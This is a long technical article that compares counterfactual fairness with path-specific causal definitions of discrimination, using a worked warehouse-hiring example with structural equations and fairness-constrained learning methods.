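# Counterfactual fairness and path-specific effects: two causal definitions of discrimination compared

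## What causal ideas do the two criteria rest on?

Counterfactual fairness and path-specific criteria are two formal definitions of discrimination by a decision rule, such as a program that approves loans. Both draw on causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if some feature of the world were different. Under counterfactual fairness, a rule is fair if its output for a person would be the same had that person belonged to another protected group. Under a path-specific criterion, a rule is fair if the protected attribute, such as race or sex, has no effect on the decision along the causal paths judged discriminatory. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced counterfactual fairness in a paper of the same name. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, built on earlier proposals that tied discrimination to causal paths and turned the path-specific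 idea into a method for fitting predictive models.

Suppose a logistics firm uses a program to score applicants for warehouse work based on their sex, their result on a physical fitness test, and the number of years they have worked without a break. Sex can affect the score in three ways. The program may add or subtract points for sex itself. Women may do worse on the fitness test on average. And if women interrupt their careers more often, their scores will be lower when the program gives points for unbroken work.

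Few people would defend awarding points for sex itself. Whether the fitness test is discriminatory depends on the job. Nabi and Shpitser remark that such a test may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting, so the same causal path can be discriminatory in one firm and legitimate in another. The career gap is harder to judge, because the firm can argue that recent experience matters, and the applicant can answer that her gap reflects who was expected to look after the children.

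Both the direct influence and the career gap occur in practice. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measured gender gaps in résumé screening by thirteen language models. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 percentage points, ten of the other twelve favored women by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two had no significant gap. On career gaps, *BiasLab* (2026) cites research that linked interrupted work histories to wage penalties of up to 31% for returning mothers. According to *BiasLab*, no known published study directly establishes whether candidates with gaps perform as well as others once hired, which weakens the firm's argument from experience.

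In this example, we stipulate that the test is an allowed influence and that the career gap and the direct use of sex are disallowed. A firm hiring accountants would need a different stipulation.

### Graphs and structural equations

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct causal influence as an arrow. In the hiring graph, A is sex (0 for a man, 1 for a woman), F is the test result, B is the years of unbroken work and Ŷ is the score. The graph has five arrows: A → F, A → B, A → Ŷ, F → Ŷ and B → Ŷ. A causal path follows arrows forward, so three causal paths lead from sex to the score: A → Ŷ, A → F → Ŷ and A → B → Ŷ. F and B are mediators, variables that A affects and that in turn affect the decision. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and because this graph has no arrow from B to F, it assumes that a long break from work does not itself make anyone less fit.

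The graph leaves out how large the influences are and what form they take. A structural causal model fills this in with a set of equations, one for each variable, that fix its value from its direct causes and from unobserved background variables, written U, which stand for everything else. For the two mediators, let the equations be

F = 5 − A + U_F

B = 3 − 2A + U_B

where U_F and U_B average zero. Men then average 5 points on the test and women 4; men average 3 years of unbroken work and women 1. U_F covers training, build, a bad night before the test. U_B covers whatever else lengthens or shortens a work history. The score has an equation as well, Ŷ = g(A, F, B), but that one is the decision rule itself. The firm wrote it and can look it up, whereas the equations for F and B are claims about the world that could be wrong.

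Structural equations look like ordinary regressions, but as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain, they also describe worlds in which someone has intervened, whereas a regression describes only the world as observed. An intervention on B, written do(B = 3), replaces the equation for B with B = 3 for everyone and leaves the other equations unchanged. The assumption that the other equations still hold after the intervention is called autonomy.

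Intervening on a variable differs from selecting people by its value. Among applicants who in fact have three years of unbroken work, the men have U_B = 0 and the women have U_B = 2, so these women have had unusually steady careers for women. The intervention do(B = 3) sets unbroken work to three years for every applicant, whatever their U_B.

### Potential outcomes and the three-step computation

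An intervention on A produces potential outcomes. F(0) is the test result an applicant would have if A were set to 0, and F(1) is the result if A were set to 1. Setting a person's sex is a thought experiment here, and a contested one. Both potential outcomes have definite values for each unit, meaning one individual or, in the model, one setting of the background variables. The potential outcome for the applicant's actual sex equals the observed result, a property called consistency, and nobody observes the other one.

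Questions about a particular person's unobserved outcome differ from questions about averages. Wang and colleagues borrow an example from a 2017 textbook. Someone offers a player $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and the player calls heads and loses. On average, the call makes no difference, but given that this player called heads and lost, calling tails would have won $10,000.

Answering an individual-level question takes three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Hardt and Recht (2021) stress in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that this procedure *defines* what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model, rather than approximating an independent fact in the model. For example, an applicant, Maria, has A = 1, F = 6 and B = 2.

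1. **Abduction** uses her record to infer her background variables. Since they enter the equations by simple addition, subtraction recovers them: U_F = 6 − (5 − 1) = 2 and U_B = 2 − (3 − 2) = 1. Maria did two points better on the test than the average woman and has one more year of unbroken work.
2. **Action** replaces her actual sex with A = 0 and changes nothing else in the model.
3. **Prediction** runs the equations again with her own background variables: F(0) = 5 − 0 + 2 = 7 and B(0) = 3 − 0 + 1 = 4.

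Had Maria been a man, according to this model, she would have scored 7 on the test and had four years of unbroken work.

Subtraction works only because the record determines U_F and U_B exactly. When a record does not determine the background variables, abduction gives a probability distribution over them, and the counterfactual is also a distribution. Kusner and colleagues define their criterion in this more general form. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses the exact version and notes that a person's counterfactual value depends on the graph and the equations.

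A man with the same record as Maria differs from her in U, so comparing the two does not show what her record would have been had she been a man. With F = 6 and B = 2, he has U_F = 1 and U_B = −1, which means he is less fit relative to other men than Maria is relative to other women, and his career has been more interrupted than most men's. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with the equation X = A + U. People who share a value of X but differ in A must also differ in U, so matching on X compares two individuals rather than one individual under two values of A.

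### Nested counterfactuals

The three steps switch A everywhere at once, but a question about particular paths requires switching it only in some places. Suppose the change in Maria's sex affects the score directly and through her work history, but not through the test. The program would then receive A = 0, B(0) = 4, and the test result she had as a woman, F(1) = 6. The resulting score is written Ŷ(0, F(1), B(0)). The general form is Y(a, M(a')), the value Y would take if A were set to a while the mediator M took the value it would have had under a'. Such expressions are called nested counterfactuals because one potential outcome sits inside another.

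| Maria's score | A | F | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ(1, F(1), B(1)), her actual application | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Ŷ(0, F(0), B(0)), sex changed along every path | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Ŷ(0, F(1), B(0)), changed along every path except the test | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Ŷ(0, F(1), B(1)), changed along the direct path only | 0 | 6 | 2 |

When A has the same value throughout, the nesting is unnecessary, and Ŷ(0, F(0), B(0)) is just Ŷ(0). Counterfactual fairness concerns the scores in the top two rows for each person, while path-specific criteria concern population averages of scores like those in the bottom two.

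The idea in the bottom row has a legal origin. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, starts from a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, sex or the like "and everything else had been the same". Pearl read "everything else" as the values the applicant's other attributes would have had under the original sex, which a nested counterfactual can express.

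Pearl also saw that this mixture is hard to observe. In principle, a researcher could record how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug, then give the same patient the drug while holding the aspirin at that level. This requires testing the same people twice, which is rarely feasible. An ordinary randomized trial cannot supply the mixture because it puts different people in its two groups. The problem is worse for Maria, because the third row of the table combines a test taken as a woman with a career lived as a man.

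### Independent errors

Calculating averages of nested counterfactuals from records requires an assumption about how the background variables relate to one another. The usual choice is the nonparametric structural equation model with independent errors (NPSEM-IE). "Nonparametric" means that the equations may have any form. The "errors" are the background variables, and "independent" means that they are mutually independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the others.

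The assumption rules out hidden common causes. For example, some applicants may have a chronic illness that the firm does not record. The illness lowers their test results and interrupts their work, so U_F and U_B tend to be low together and are not independent. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give a similar example with an unobserved common cause of a mediator and the outcome. The errors in their example are independent in the full system but not once it is restricted to the recorded variables. Adding the illness as a variable always restores independence in the model, and Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020), in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, describe this approach as standard practice, but the model then contains a variable missing from the data.

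Nabi and Shpitser note that sex is assigned by chance at conception, so in the general population it seems to share no hidden causes with other variables. This may not be enough to rule out hidden correlations in a pool of applicants. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) uses police stops to show how selection can make race correlate with hidden traits that also influence who gets stopped. Sex could likewise correlate with hidden traits among people who apply for a warehouse job.

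Wang and colleagues show that the errors in an NPSEM-IE can always be written as lists of potential outcomes, so that U_F is the applicant's (F(0), F(1)) and U_B is (B(0), B(1)). Independent errors then mean that one variable's list is independent of another variable's list. This assumption doesn't restrict how the entries within a single list are related, so it leaves open how Maria's test result as a woman is related to her result as a man.

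A small change to the example shows this. The test equation becomes F = 5 − A + (1 − 2A)U_F, with U_F distributed symmetrically around zero. Men's results are now 5 + U_F and women's are 4 − U_F. The graph is unchanged, the errors are still independent, and the distribution of results within each sex is the same as before. But Maria's 6 now implies U_F = −2, so as a man she would have scored 3, not 7. Hardt and Recht state the general fact that two models can share a graph and behave identically under every intervention, yet give different answers to counterfactual questions. The 7 came from the additive form of the original equation, in which being a woman lowers every applicant's result by exactly one point.

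Independent errors between different variables, however, are a very strong assumption. For three variables with two values each, Wang and colleagues find that describing the joint distribution of all the potential outcomes takes 127 numbers without assumptions, 123 if unmeasured confounding of the treatment and the outcome is ruled out, and 19 if the errors are independent. Most of the 104 constraints added by the last step are cross-world, meaning that they relate potential outcomes of different variables under conflicting settings. Even a randomized experiment could not test these cross-world constraints. In the hiring case, one of them makes F(1) independent of B(0), so how applicants would do on the test as women carries no information about how long they would have worked without a break as men. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World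 Mixtures*, describe such assumptions as still controversial, and rival "single-world" models do without them.

### Identification

A causal quantity is identified when the stated assumptions make it computable from the distribution of the observed data. If a quantity is not identified, even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine its value.

Three quantities from the hiring case require progressively stronger assumptions. The average of F(1) − F(0) is identified if sex is independent of the background variables. Under either version of the test equation, it equals the women's average on the test minus the men's, 4 − 5 = −1. Identifying the average of Ŷ(0, F(1), B(0)) also requires the cross-world independence of F(1) and B(0), which the NPSEM-IE implies. Even the NPSEM-IE does not identify Maria's own F(0). Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of structural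 equations fit the same data, including data from experiments on every variable, and that the choice among them is ultimately a conjecture.

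## What does counterfactual fairness require of a decision rule?

Suppose the logistics firm ignores sex and adds the test result to the years of unbroken work, Ŷ = F + B. Maria gets 6 + 2 = 8. With the record she would have had as a man, 7 and 4, she would have gotten 11. Every woman in the model loses three points under this rule, one through the test and two through her work history, so the rule is not counterfactually fair even though it ignores sex. Adding three points for women, Ŷ = F + B + 3A, offsets that loss and makes the rule counterfactually fair. Maria then gets 11, the same score she would have gotten as a man.

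### The definition

Let X stand for everything in the record apart from the protected attribute, here the pair (F, B). Kusner and colleagues call a rule counterfactually fair if, for every record X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a') = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every value a' that A can take.

Since a is the person's actual value of A, Ŷ(a) is the output they get, and Ŷ(a') is the output they would have got with A changed along every path. Both sides condition on the same evidence, so A appears with two values on the right. These values don't conflict, because A = a describes the actual person and is used to infer their background variables U (abduction), while a' describes the hypothetical world in which the rule then runs (action and prediction). The probability P reflects any remaining uncertainty about U after abduction. In Maria's case there is none,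 so each side puts probability one on a single number, and the definition requires only that the two numbers be equal.

Counterfactual fairness conditions on evidence about the applicant, but not on the decision. A 2016 textbook had proposed conditioning on the decision too, to judge an existing practice. Kusner and colleagues object that this makes no sense for a rule no one has designed yet, because its output cannot be evidence about the applicant.

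Counterfactual fairness also does not require a decision rule to be accurate. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that a coin toss would satisfy the definition. The definition restricts the information a rule may use and leaves the designer to predict as well as possible within that limit.

### Variables that the protected attribute does not cause

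The descendants of A are the variables that A affects, directly or through other variables. The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that are not descendants of A. Kusner and colleagues prove that any function of such variables is counterfactually fair.

For a fixed setting u of the background variables, the value of a non-descendant W of A depends only on u, W's own equation, and the equations of W's ancestors. A is not one of those ancestors, since otherwise W would be a descendant of A. Replacing the equation for A with A = a or A = a' therefore doesn't change W, so W(a) = W(a'), and a rule Ŷ = g(W) gives the same output in both cases. This is true for every u, so the two sides of the definition agree whatever probabilities abduction assigns to the different settings.

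The background variables U_F and U_B in the equations for F and B are not descendants of sex, A, so any function of them is counterfactually fair. The rule with the three-point bonus is such a function. Its inputs F and B are both descendants of A, but substituting their equations gives F + B + 3A = 8 + U_F + U_B, which does not depend on A. A rule may use descendants of A as long as its overall dependence on A cancels out, which rarely happens by accident.

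The lemma also allows a rule to use the causes of A. If an applicant's own race is protected but her mother's race is not, a rule that scores applicants on their mother's race satisfies the definition. Kusner and colleagues attribute this result to the list of protected attributes, and say that one should typically expect the list to include the causes of anything on it. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, treat that remark as a requirement of the criterion and object that it is very hard to meet, because the analyst would have to measure every ancestor of race or sex. Silva, who co-wrote the definition, accepts that the original wording was confusing but denies that it was ever a requirement. Choosing what to protect is a value judgment that people have to make before they can apply the definition.

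### The red car

An ordinary regression can produce a cancelling term like the three-point bonus. In an example of Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict a driver's accident rate, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also a preference for red cars, X. Drivers of a certain race, A, are more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. In linear form,

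X = αA + βU

Y = γU

where A is independent of U and none of the coefficients is zero.

Suppose the insurer regresses accidents on car color alone. Least squares gives Ŷ = λX, with

λ = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U),

where v_U and v_A are the variances of U and A. For a driver with aggression u, the prediction is λ(αa + βu). Changing a to a' with u held fixed moves it by λα(a' − a), which is not zero. The same driver would pay a different premium had they been of another race, so the rule fails, even though race is not among its inputs.

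Now suppose the insurer regresses on color and race together. The equation for X gives U = (X − αA)/β, and so

Y = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A

holds exactly. Least squares finds an exact linear relation where one exists, so these are the fitted coefficients. For a driver with race a and aggression u, the prediction is

(γ/β)(αa + βu) − (αγ/β)a = γu.

The race term cancels the part of car color that comes from race. For example, if α = β = 1, γ = 2, v_A = 1/4 and v_U = 3/4, then λ is 1.5, so changing race from 0 to 1 changes the color-only prediction by 1.5. The regression on both is 2X − 2A, so the same change adds 2 through color and subtracts 2 through race, leaving the prediction unchanged. In this example, dropping the protected attribute from the inputs, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, introduces unfairness that wasn't there before.

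The cancellation depends on race having no effect on accidents. In another of the paper's examples, a city predicts arrests from where people live. Segregated housing makes race (A) a cause of neighborhood (X), and heavier policing makes neighborhood a cause of arrests (Y), so Y = γU + θX. Regressing on X and A again recovers Y exactly, but the prediction is now (γ + βθ)u + αθa, which still depends on race, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. An accurate regression reproduces whatever effect race has on arrests, so the analyst has to build the fair rule from U.

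### Three levels of assumption

U is not in the data, so how much of it a rule can use depends on what the analyst is willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions.

At Level 1, the rule uses only recorded variables that A does not affect. The analyst needs to know only which variables these are, not the rest of the causal model. The warehouse record contains no such variables, because sex affects both the test result and the work history. This problem is common when A is a protected demographic attribute.

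At Level 2, the analyst assumes that an unrecorded variable influences the record without fully determining it. The firm might assume that sex does not affect an applicant's stamina, K, and that stamina raises both the test result and the years of unbroken work, though both also depend a good deal on chance. The firm then infers a probability distribution over K from the record, and the rule uses that distribution.

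At Level 3, the equations determine every variable once the background variables are given, usually with an error term added to each equation, as in the original warehouse equations. The record then determines the errors exactly (2 and 1 for Maria), and the rule can use them directly as inputs. Level 3 extracts the most information from the record, but the assumed form of the equations may be wrong. When *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) fitted linear additive equations to records of US law students, some of the counterfactual students had grade averages above 4.0, the top of the scale.

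### FairLearning

Kusner and colleagues turn the lemma into a training procedure, FairLearning. It takes a causal model and a set of training records (a, x, y), where y is the outcome to predict.

1. For each person, draw m values of U from the distribution that the causal model gives for U when A = a and X = x. The outcome y plays no part in this step, because the firm will not know the outcome for a new applicant.
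2. Replace the person's record with m copies, and attach one of the drawn values to each.
3. Fit a predictor g to the enlarged data by minimizing an ordinary measure of error. Its only inputs are U and the recorded non-descendants of A.
4. For a new applicant, average g over the distribution of U given that applicant's own a and x, and report the average.

The procedure uses sex or race only to infer U. It needs this information because, without knowing that Maria is a woman, the firm could not tell that her 6 on the test is two points above what the model predicts.

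Later methods use more of a person's record. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two that use both the actual and the counterfactual version of that person. One averages the two versions before making a prediction, and the other averages the two predictions, weighting each by how common that value of A is. Under the rule F + B, for instance, Maria scores 8 as a woman and 11 as a man. If the sexes are equally common, the weighted average is 9.5, and it would be the same if she were actually a man.

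### One person under two values of A

The rule F + B + 3A is counterfactually fair to both Maria and a man with the identical record, F = 6 and B = 2, even though it gives her 11 points and him 8 because of the three-point bonus for women. If he had been a woman, he would have had 5 on the test and no unbroken work, and with the bonus he would still have scored 8.

Kusner and colleagues work out the size of such a gap for their equation X = A + U. Let the rule be Ŷ = λU, which passes by the lemma. Among people who share X = x, the effect of A is

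Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction have the same distribution as it would if their protected attribute A had been different, including any changes that A would have caused in their other features. It does not require equal predictions for people with the same features X but different values of A. Suppose X = A + U, where U is a background variable that A does not affect, and the decision rule is Ŷ = λ(X − A). The prediction then equals λU, so the rule is counterfactually fair. If X is instead held fixed at x, the predictions under a and a' differ whenever λ ≠ 0 and a ≠ a': E[Ŷ | do(A = a), X = x] − E[Ŷ | do(A = a'), X = x] = λ(x − a) − λ(x − a') = λ(a' − a).

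Each person's score stays at λu whatever happens to A, but this contrast is nonzero because matching on X compares different people. Silva calls it nonsensical as a causal effect, since the same person will not in general have X = x under both values of A.

Averages over the whole population can mislead in the opposite direction. Loftus and colleagues imagine a rule that depends on A and on a hidden trait that half the population has. People with the trait get a 1 if A = 1 and a 0 if A = 0, and people without it get the reverse. The average decision is one half whether A is set to 0 or 1 for everyone, so A has no average effect. But changing A would reverse the decision for every person, which an individual-level criterion should detect.

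### Individuals or averages?

The definition rules out the reversing rule only if the record contains information about the hidden trait. Otherwise, abduction leaves the trait's two values equally likely, both sides of the equation equal one half, and the rule satisfies the definition.

The meaning of the definition is disputed. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish a unit-level reading, on which Ŷ(a) = Ŷ(a') must hold for every setting u, from a population-level reading, on which only the probabilities given the record must match. They prove that the population-level version requires the differences between individual outcomes to average zero over everyone who could have that record. In their view, the original paper is ambiguous between the two readings. It states the definition in terms of probabilities, but for what they take to be a fixed unit u. They prove that this hybrid reduces to the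 unit-level version, because nothing is random once u is fixed.

Silva replies that they misread the notation. The capital U in the definition denotes a random variable, so the definition requires equality in distribution given the record. He traces the confusion to Judea Pearl's habit of using u both as a label for a person and as a value of the background variables. Silva still counts the definition as individual-level, because it compares the same person under two values of A. He grants that the distributions can match while the individual outputs differ, but only in "essentially useless scenarios". His example is a rule that adds random noise from one source when A = 0 and from a separate, identically distributed source when A = 1.

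Silva's reading fits the wording better, because conditioning on a record would be pointless if the person's background were already fixed. But the gap he dismisses is wider than he suggests. In an appendix, Kusner and colleagues consider a stricter version, P(Ŷ(a) = Ŷ(a') | X = x, A = a) = 1, and set it aside as less elegant. They add that the two versions coincide whenever the output is a deterministic function of U and X. The reversing rule is a counterexample. If X is a copy of A, the rule is a deterministic function of X and the hidden trait, and it satisfies the original definition but fails the stricter one for everybody.

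Other researchers are divided between the two versions. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, had already given the unit-level version its own name, strong counterfactual fairness. *FairPFN* (2025) measures individual errors with U held fixed. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), whose central claim Silva rejects, takes the probability over the possible values of u given the record.

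### Rules computed from the record

For most rules in use the choice of reading makes almost no difference. A scoring program normally computes its output from the record and nothing else, so that Ŷ = h(A, X) for some fixed function h. Take everyone with A = a and X = x. By consistency, X(a) = x for each of them, and they all actually receive h(a, x). The left side of the definition therefore puts probability one on that number. The right side must do the same:

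P(Ŷ(a') = h(a, x) | X = x, A = a) = 1.

So everyone with this record, apart from a set with probability zero, would have received the same score under a'. Gains for some cannot offset losses for others, because any difference between their scores would spread the right side over more than one number. The argument works only if the criterion equates whole distributions. A criterion that equated only average scores would allow a rule under which half the people with a given record gained a point and the other half lost one.

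Auditors can therefore check a decision rule h by comparing each record with its counterfactual counterpart. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* describes a test of whether h gives both the same output. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* counts how many rejections would become acceptances and how many acceptances would become rejections.

By the same argument, FairLearning has a weakness at Level 2. The lemma covers g(U), but the procedure reports the average of g given the record, which depends on A and X. Suppose a pass-or-fail fitness test measures stamina perfectly in men but is a coin toss for women. Suppose also that stamina is 0 or 1, with half of each sex at each value, and that g returns stamina. A man who passes gets a score of 1. Had he been a woman with the same stamina, the test would have carried no information and the reported score would have been one half.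 This problem does not arise at Level 3, because the record determines U and no averaging is needed.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, avoid the forced equality by defining the counterfactual differently. In their example, a student's coursework depends on gender, ability and chance disturbances, such as a distracting neighbor during homework. Their counterfactual keeps the student's ability but redraws the disturbances at random, even when gender is unchanged. The left side of the definition is then no longer a single number, so the first step of the proof no longer holds. Assuming that ability can be determined from the record, they show that counterfactual fairness now requires scores to have the same distribution in every group among students of equal ability. An individual student's score may still differ between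 the two worlds.

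## What does a path-specific criterion require?

Counterfactual fairness corrects for every disadvantage Maria has because she is a woman, including the point she lost on the fitness test. But the firm has stipulated that the test is an allowed influence. A path-specific criterion does not restore that point, and requires only that sex have no effect directly or through the career gap. To state this exactly, we need to measure the effect of sex along only some paths.

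### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose the program adds the test result to the years of unbroken work and takes off two points for being a woman, Ŷ = F + B − 2A. Men then average 8 and women 3, so the total effect of sex is −5. To isolate the direct path, switch A from 0 to 1 in the program but leave both mediators at the values they would have had for a man. The result is the natural direct effect:

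NDE = E[Ŷ(1, F(0), B(0))] − E[Ŷ(0)] = 6 − 8 = −2.

The natural indirect effect switches the mediators instead, and leaves the program's own sex input at 0:

NIE = E[Ŷ(0, F(1), B(1))] − E[Ŷ(0)] = 5 − 8 = −3.

James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the direct effect in this way in 1992 and called it "pure". According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted their definition in 2001 and renamed it "natural". The indirect effect had been harder to define, because an analyst can block the indirect paths by holding the mediators constant, but a direct arrow has no variable to hold constant. Pearl avoided this problem by switching inputs instead of fixing variables. In hiring, the direct effect is the expected change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they were women's. The indirect effect is the expected change if men acquired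 the same qualifications as women. It also predicts how much of the gap would remain after a ban on asking applicants their sex, provided employers had no other way to tell.

A controlled direct effect is the effect of treatment when the mediator is fixed at one chosen level for everybody. A natural direct effect instead holds the mediator at the level each person would have without treatment. Suppose the patient in Pearl's aspirin example takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the aspirin level without treatment is zero. It has a controlled direct effect if the analyst fixes the aspirin at a positive dose.

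The direct and indirect effects above add up to the total effect, but only because the rule is linear. Suppose instead that the program gives men a full point for each year of unbroken work and women half a point, and does not otherwise use sex. Men still average 8, and women average 4.5, so the total effect is −3.5. The natural direct effect is −1.5 and Pearl's indirect effect is −3, which add up to −4.5 instead. Nabi and Shpitser define the indirect effect as E[Ŷ(1)] − E[Ŷ(1, F(0), B(0))], which is −2 here. With this definition, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) extends the same pairing to arbitrary sets of paths.

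The size of the direct effect also depends on the baseline. With men's work histories, the half-point rule would lower women's scores by 1.5 points on average. With women's own, shorter histories, it lowers them by only 0.5. A rejected woman who asks how the firm would have treated her as a man with "everything else" the same is asking about the 0.5-point effect. Pearl's formula for the hiring case instead takes men as the baseline and gives 1.5 points.

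### Effects along chosen paths

The indirect effect lumps the test together with the career gap. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives this as the reason for moving to path-specific effects, since an indirect effect can be partly explainable and partly discriminatory. In a path-specific effect, A takes its changed value along the chosen paths and its baseline value along all the others. For the two disallowed paths of the original rule, Ŷ = F + B − 2A, it is

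PSE = E[Ŷ(1, F(0), B(1))] − E[Ŷ(0)] = 4 − 8 = −4.

The criterion requires this number to be zero, or at least small.

Pearl's general method works one arrow at a time. Each structural equation uses the updated values of its inputs along the chosen arrows and their baseline values along the rest. Suppose long breaks did make people less fit, so that the graph had an extra arrow B → F, and the firm disallowed every path through the career gap. The test equation would then use a man's sex but a woman's work history, and the score would be Ŷ(1, F(0, B(1)), B(1)).

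Nabi and Shpitser discuss a case with this structure. A construction agency hires on a strength test, and the number of children an applicant has may affect both the test result and the decision. They allow the path from sex through the test but not the direct path or the influence of the number of children. But their formula for this case is wrong. It switches sex only along the path through the test, so bounding it would remove the one influence they meant to keep.

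### The closest fair distribution

A path-specific effect measures discrimination in an existing rule, but Nabi and Shpitser also wanted to train a new one. Suppose the firm has a file of past applicants and the scores recruiters gave them, and each score, Y, equals F + B − 2A plus random noise. A program trained on this file in the ordinary way would reproduce the penalty for women.

In Nabi and Shpitser's method, the analyst first names the disallowed paths and sets a lower and an upper bound, ε_l and ε_u, on the effect along them. Setting both to zero removes the effect. The analyst then looks for a distribution p* that satisfies the bounds and is otherwise as close as possible to p, the distribution that produced the data. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under p of log(p/p*), which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Nabi and Shpitser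 describe p* as a hypothetical "fair world".

With a finite file, they approximate p* by constrained maximum likelihood:

maximize L(D; α) subject to ε_l ≤ g(D) ≤ ε_u.

Here D is the data, α is the set of model parameters, L is the probability the model assigns to the data, and g is an estimate of the path-specific effect. Without the constraint, this is the standard way to fit a statistical model, and with enough data it finds the model distribution closest to p.

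In the warehouse case, the disallowed effect is w_A + w_Bθ, where w_A and w_B are the coefficients of sex and work history (B) in the equation for Y, and θ is the coefficient of sex in the equation for B. In the file, it is −2 + 1 × (−2) = −4. Setting w_A and θ to zero would remove it, but so would changing only w_A, from −2 to +2. Because the constraint applies to the sum, one disallowed path can offset another, and fitting selects the solution with the highest likelihood. When the direct path is the only disallowed one and the outcome equation is linear, the effect is w_A, and constraining it to zero amounts to dropping sex from the regression.

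The next applicant comes from p, not p*. Maria's work history comes from a world in which women's careers are interrupted more often, so using it in a model of the fair world would bring back the disallowed effect. Nabi and Shpitser therefore use only W, the variables whose distribution is the same in both worlds. The program predicts E*[Y | W], the average outcome in the fair world among people with the same values of W, and averages over everything else. They accept that this ignores known facts about the applicant, since they argue that using all the information "as effectively as possible" is what makes the ordinary prediction discriminatory.

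Their paper leaves open how much to put into W. A larger W uses more of each applicant's record but leaves fewer parts of the model free to change, so p* ends up further from p.

The constraint also depends on the accuracy of the estimate g. In a simulation, Nabi and Shpitser generated data with a direct effect of about 3 and fitted an outcome model of the wrong form. The effect estimated from the fitted model was within the bound of ±0.5, but an estimator that did not depend on the outcome model gave a remaining effect of 3.07. Nabi and Shpitser recommend such estimators whenever the analyst chooses the outcome model for predictive accuracy.

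The same procedure can also strengthen an effect. Nabi and Shpitser suggest representing affirmative action as a lower bound, away from zero, on the effect of race along paths that a university considers valid, such as the path through academic merit.

### Adjusting the predictions directly

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, keep the distribution of applicants as it is and constrain only the prediction function. The program can then use the whole record, because new applicants come from the same distribution on which the constraint was evaluated. For squared error, they derive the best constrained predictor in closed form:

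ψ*(z) = ψ(z) − Θ · D(z)/σ².

Here z is the full record including A, ψ is the best unconstrained predictor, and Θ is the disallowed effect under ψ. D(z) measures how much changing the prediction for z would change that effect, and σ² is the average of D² over the population. The adjustments average zero and raise the mean squared error by Θ²/σ². For yes-or-no outcomes scored by log loss, finding the solution requires solving a quadratic equation and searching for the multiplier that brings the effect to zero.

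To apply the formula to the warehouse, suppose half the applicants are women and U_F is normal with variance 1. D is then −2 for every man. For a woman with test result f, it is 2 × p(f | man)/p(f | woman), which grows with f because high results are more typical of men. The unconstrained predictor is F + B − 2A, and Θ is −4. Every man loses about 1.1 points. Maria, who has a 6 on the test, gains 4.8 points, for a total of 10.8. A woman with an average record (4 on the test and one year of unbroken work) gains only 0.7, for a total of 3.7.

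The disallowed effect is now zero on average, but not for either woman. If Maria's sex were changed along the disallowed paths only, she would get 8.9, about two points less than she gets as a woman. The average woman would get 5.9, more than two points above her actual score. The formula concentrates the correction on women whose test results look like men's, because a given amount of squared error changes the average effect most when it comes from adjusting their scores.

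### Versions for individuals

Three proposals apply the path-specific idea to one person at a time. Kusner and colleagues put theirs in the supplement to their 2017 paper. It keeps the definition of counterfactual fairness but holds every covariate that lies on no disallowed path at its observed value. Writing x_off for those values, it requires

P(Ŷ(a, x_off) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a', x_off) = y | X = x, A = a).

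For Maria, the test stays at 6 while her work history changes from 2 to 4. The rule F + B − 2A fails because it gives her 6 as a woman and 10 in the comparison, while F + B + 2A gives her 10 in both cases.

They illustrate this with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the university's graduate programs admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women, mainly because more women applied to the most selective departments. If the analyst regards the choice of department as the applicant's own, the definition holds it fixed and tests only for a direct effect of gender.

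This version fails when an allowed and a disallowed path run through the same variable. If long breaks make people less fit, the test F lies on the disallowed path A → B → F → Ŷ, so the definition no longer holds it fixed. With no other variable to hold fixed, the requirement becomes counterfactual fairness, which also rules out effects along the allowed path A → F → Ŷ.

Loftus and colleagues replace the fixed values with nested counterfactuals, which can send different values of A into the same variable. In the original warehouse graph, they require Ŷ(0, F(1), B(0)) and Ŷ(1, F(1), B(1)) to have the same distribution given Maria's record. They say a rule meets this condition if its inputs are the test result, the background variable U_B and every version of the work history, one for each value of A. For Maria, the rule can use both 2 years as a woman and 4 years as a man, as long as it doesn't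 depend on which number is the real one.

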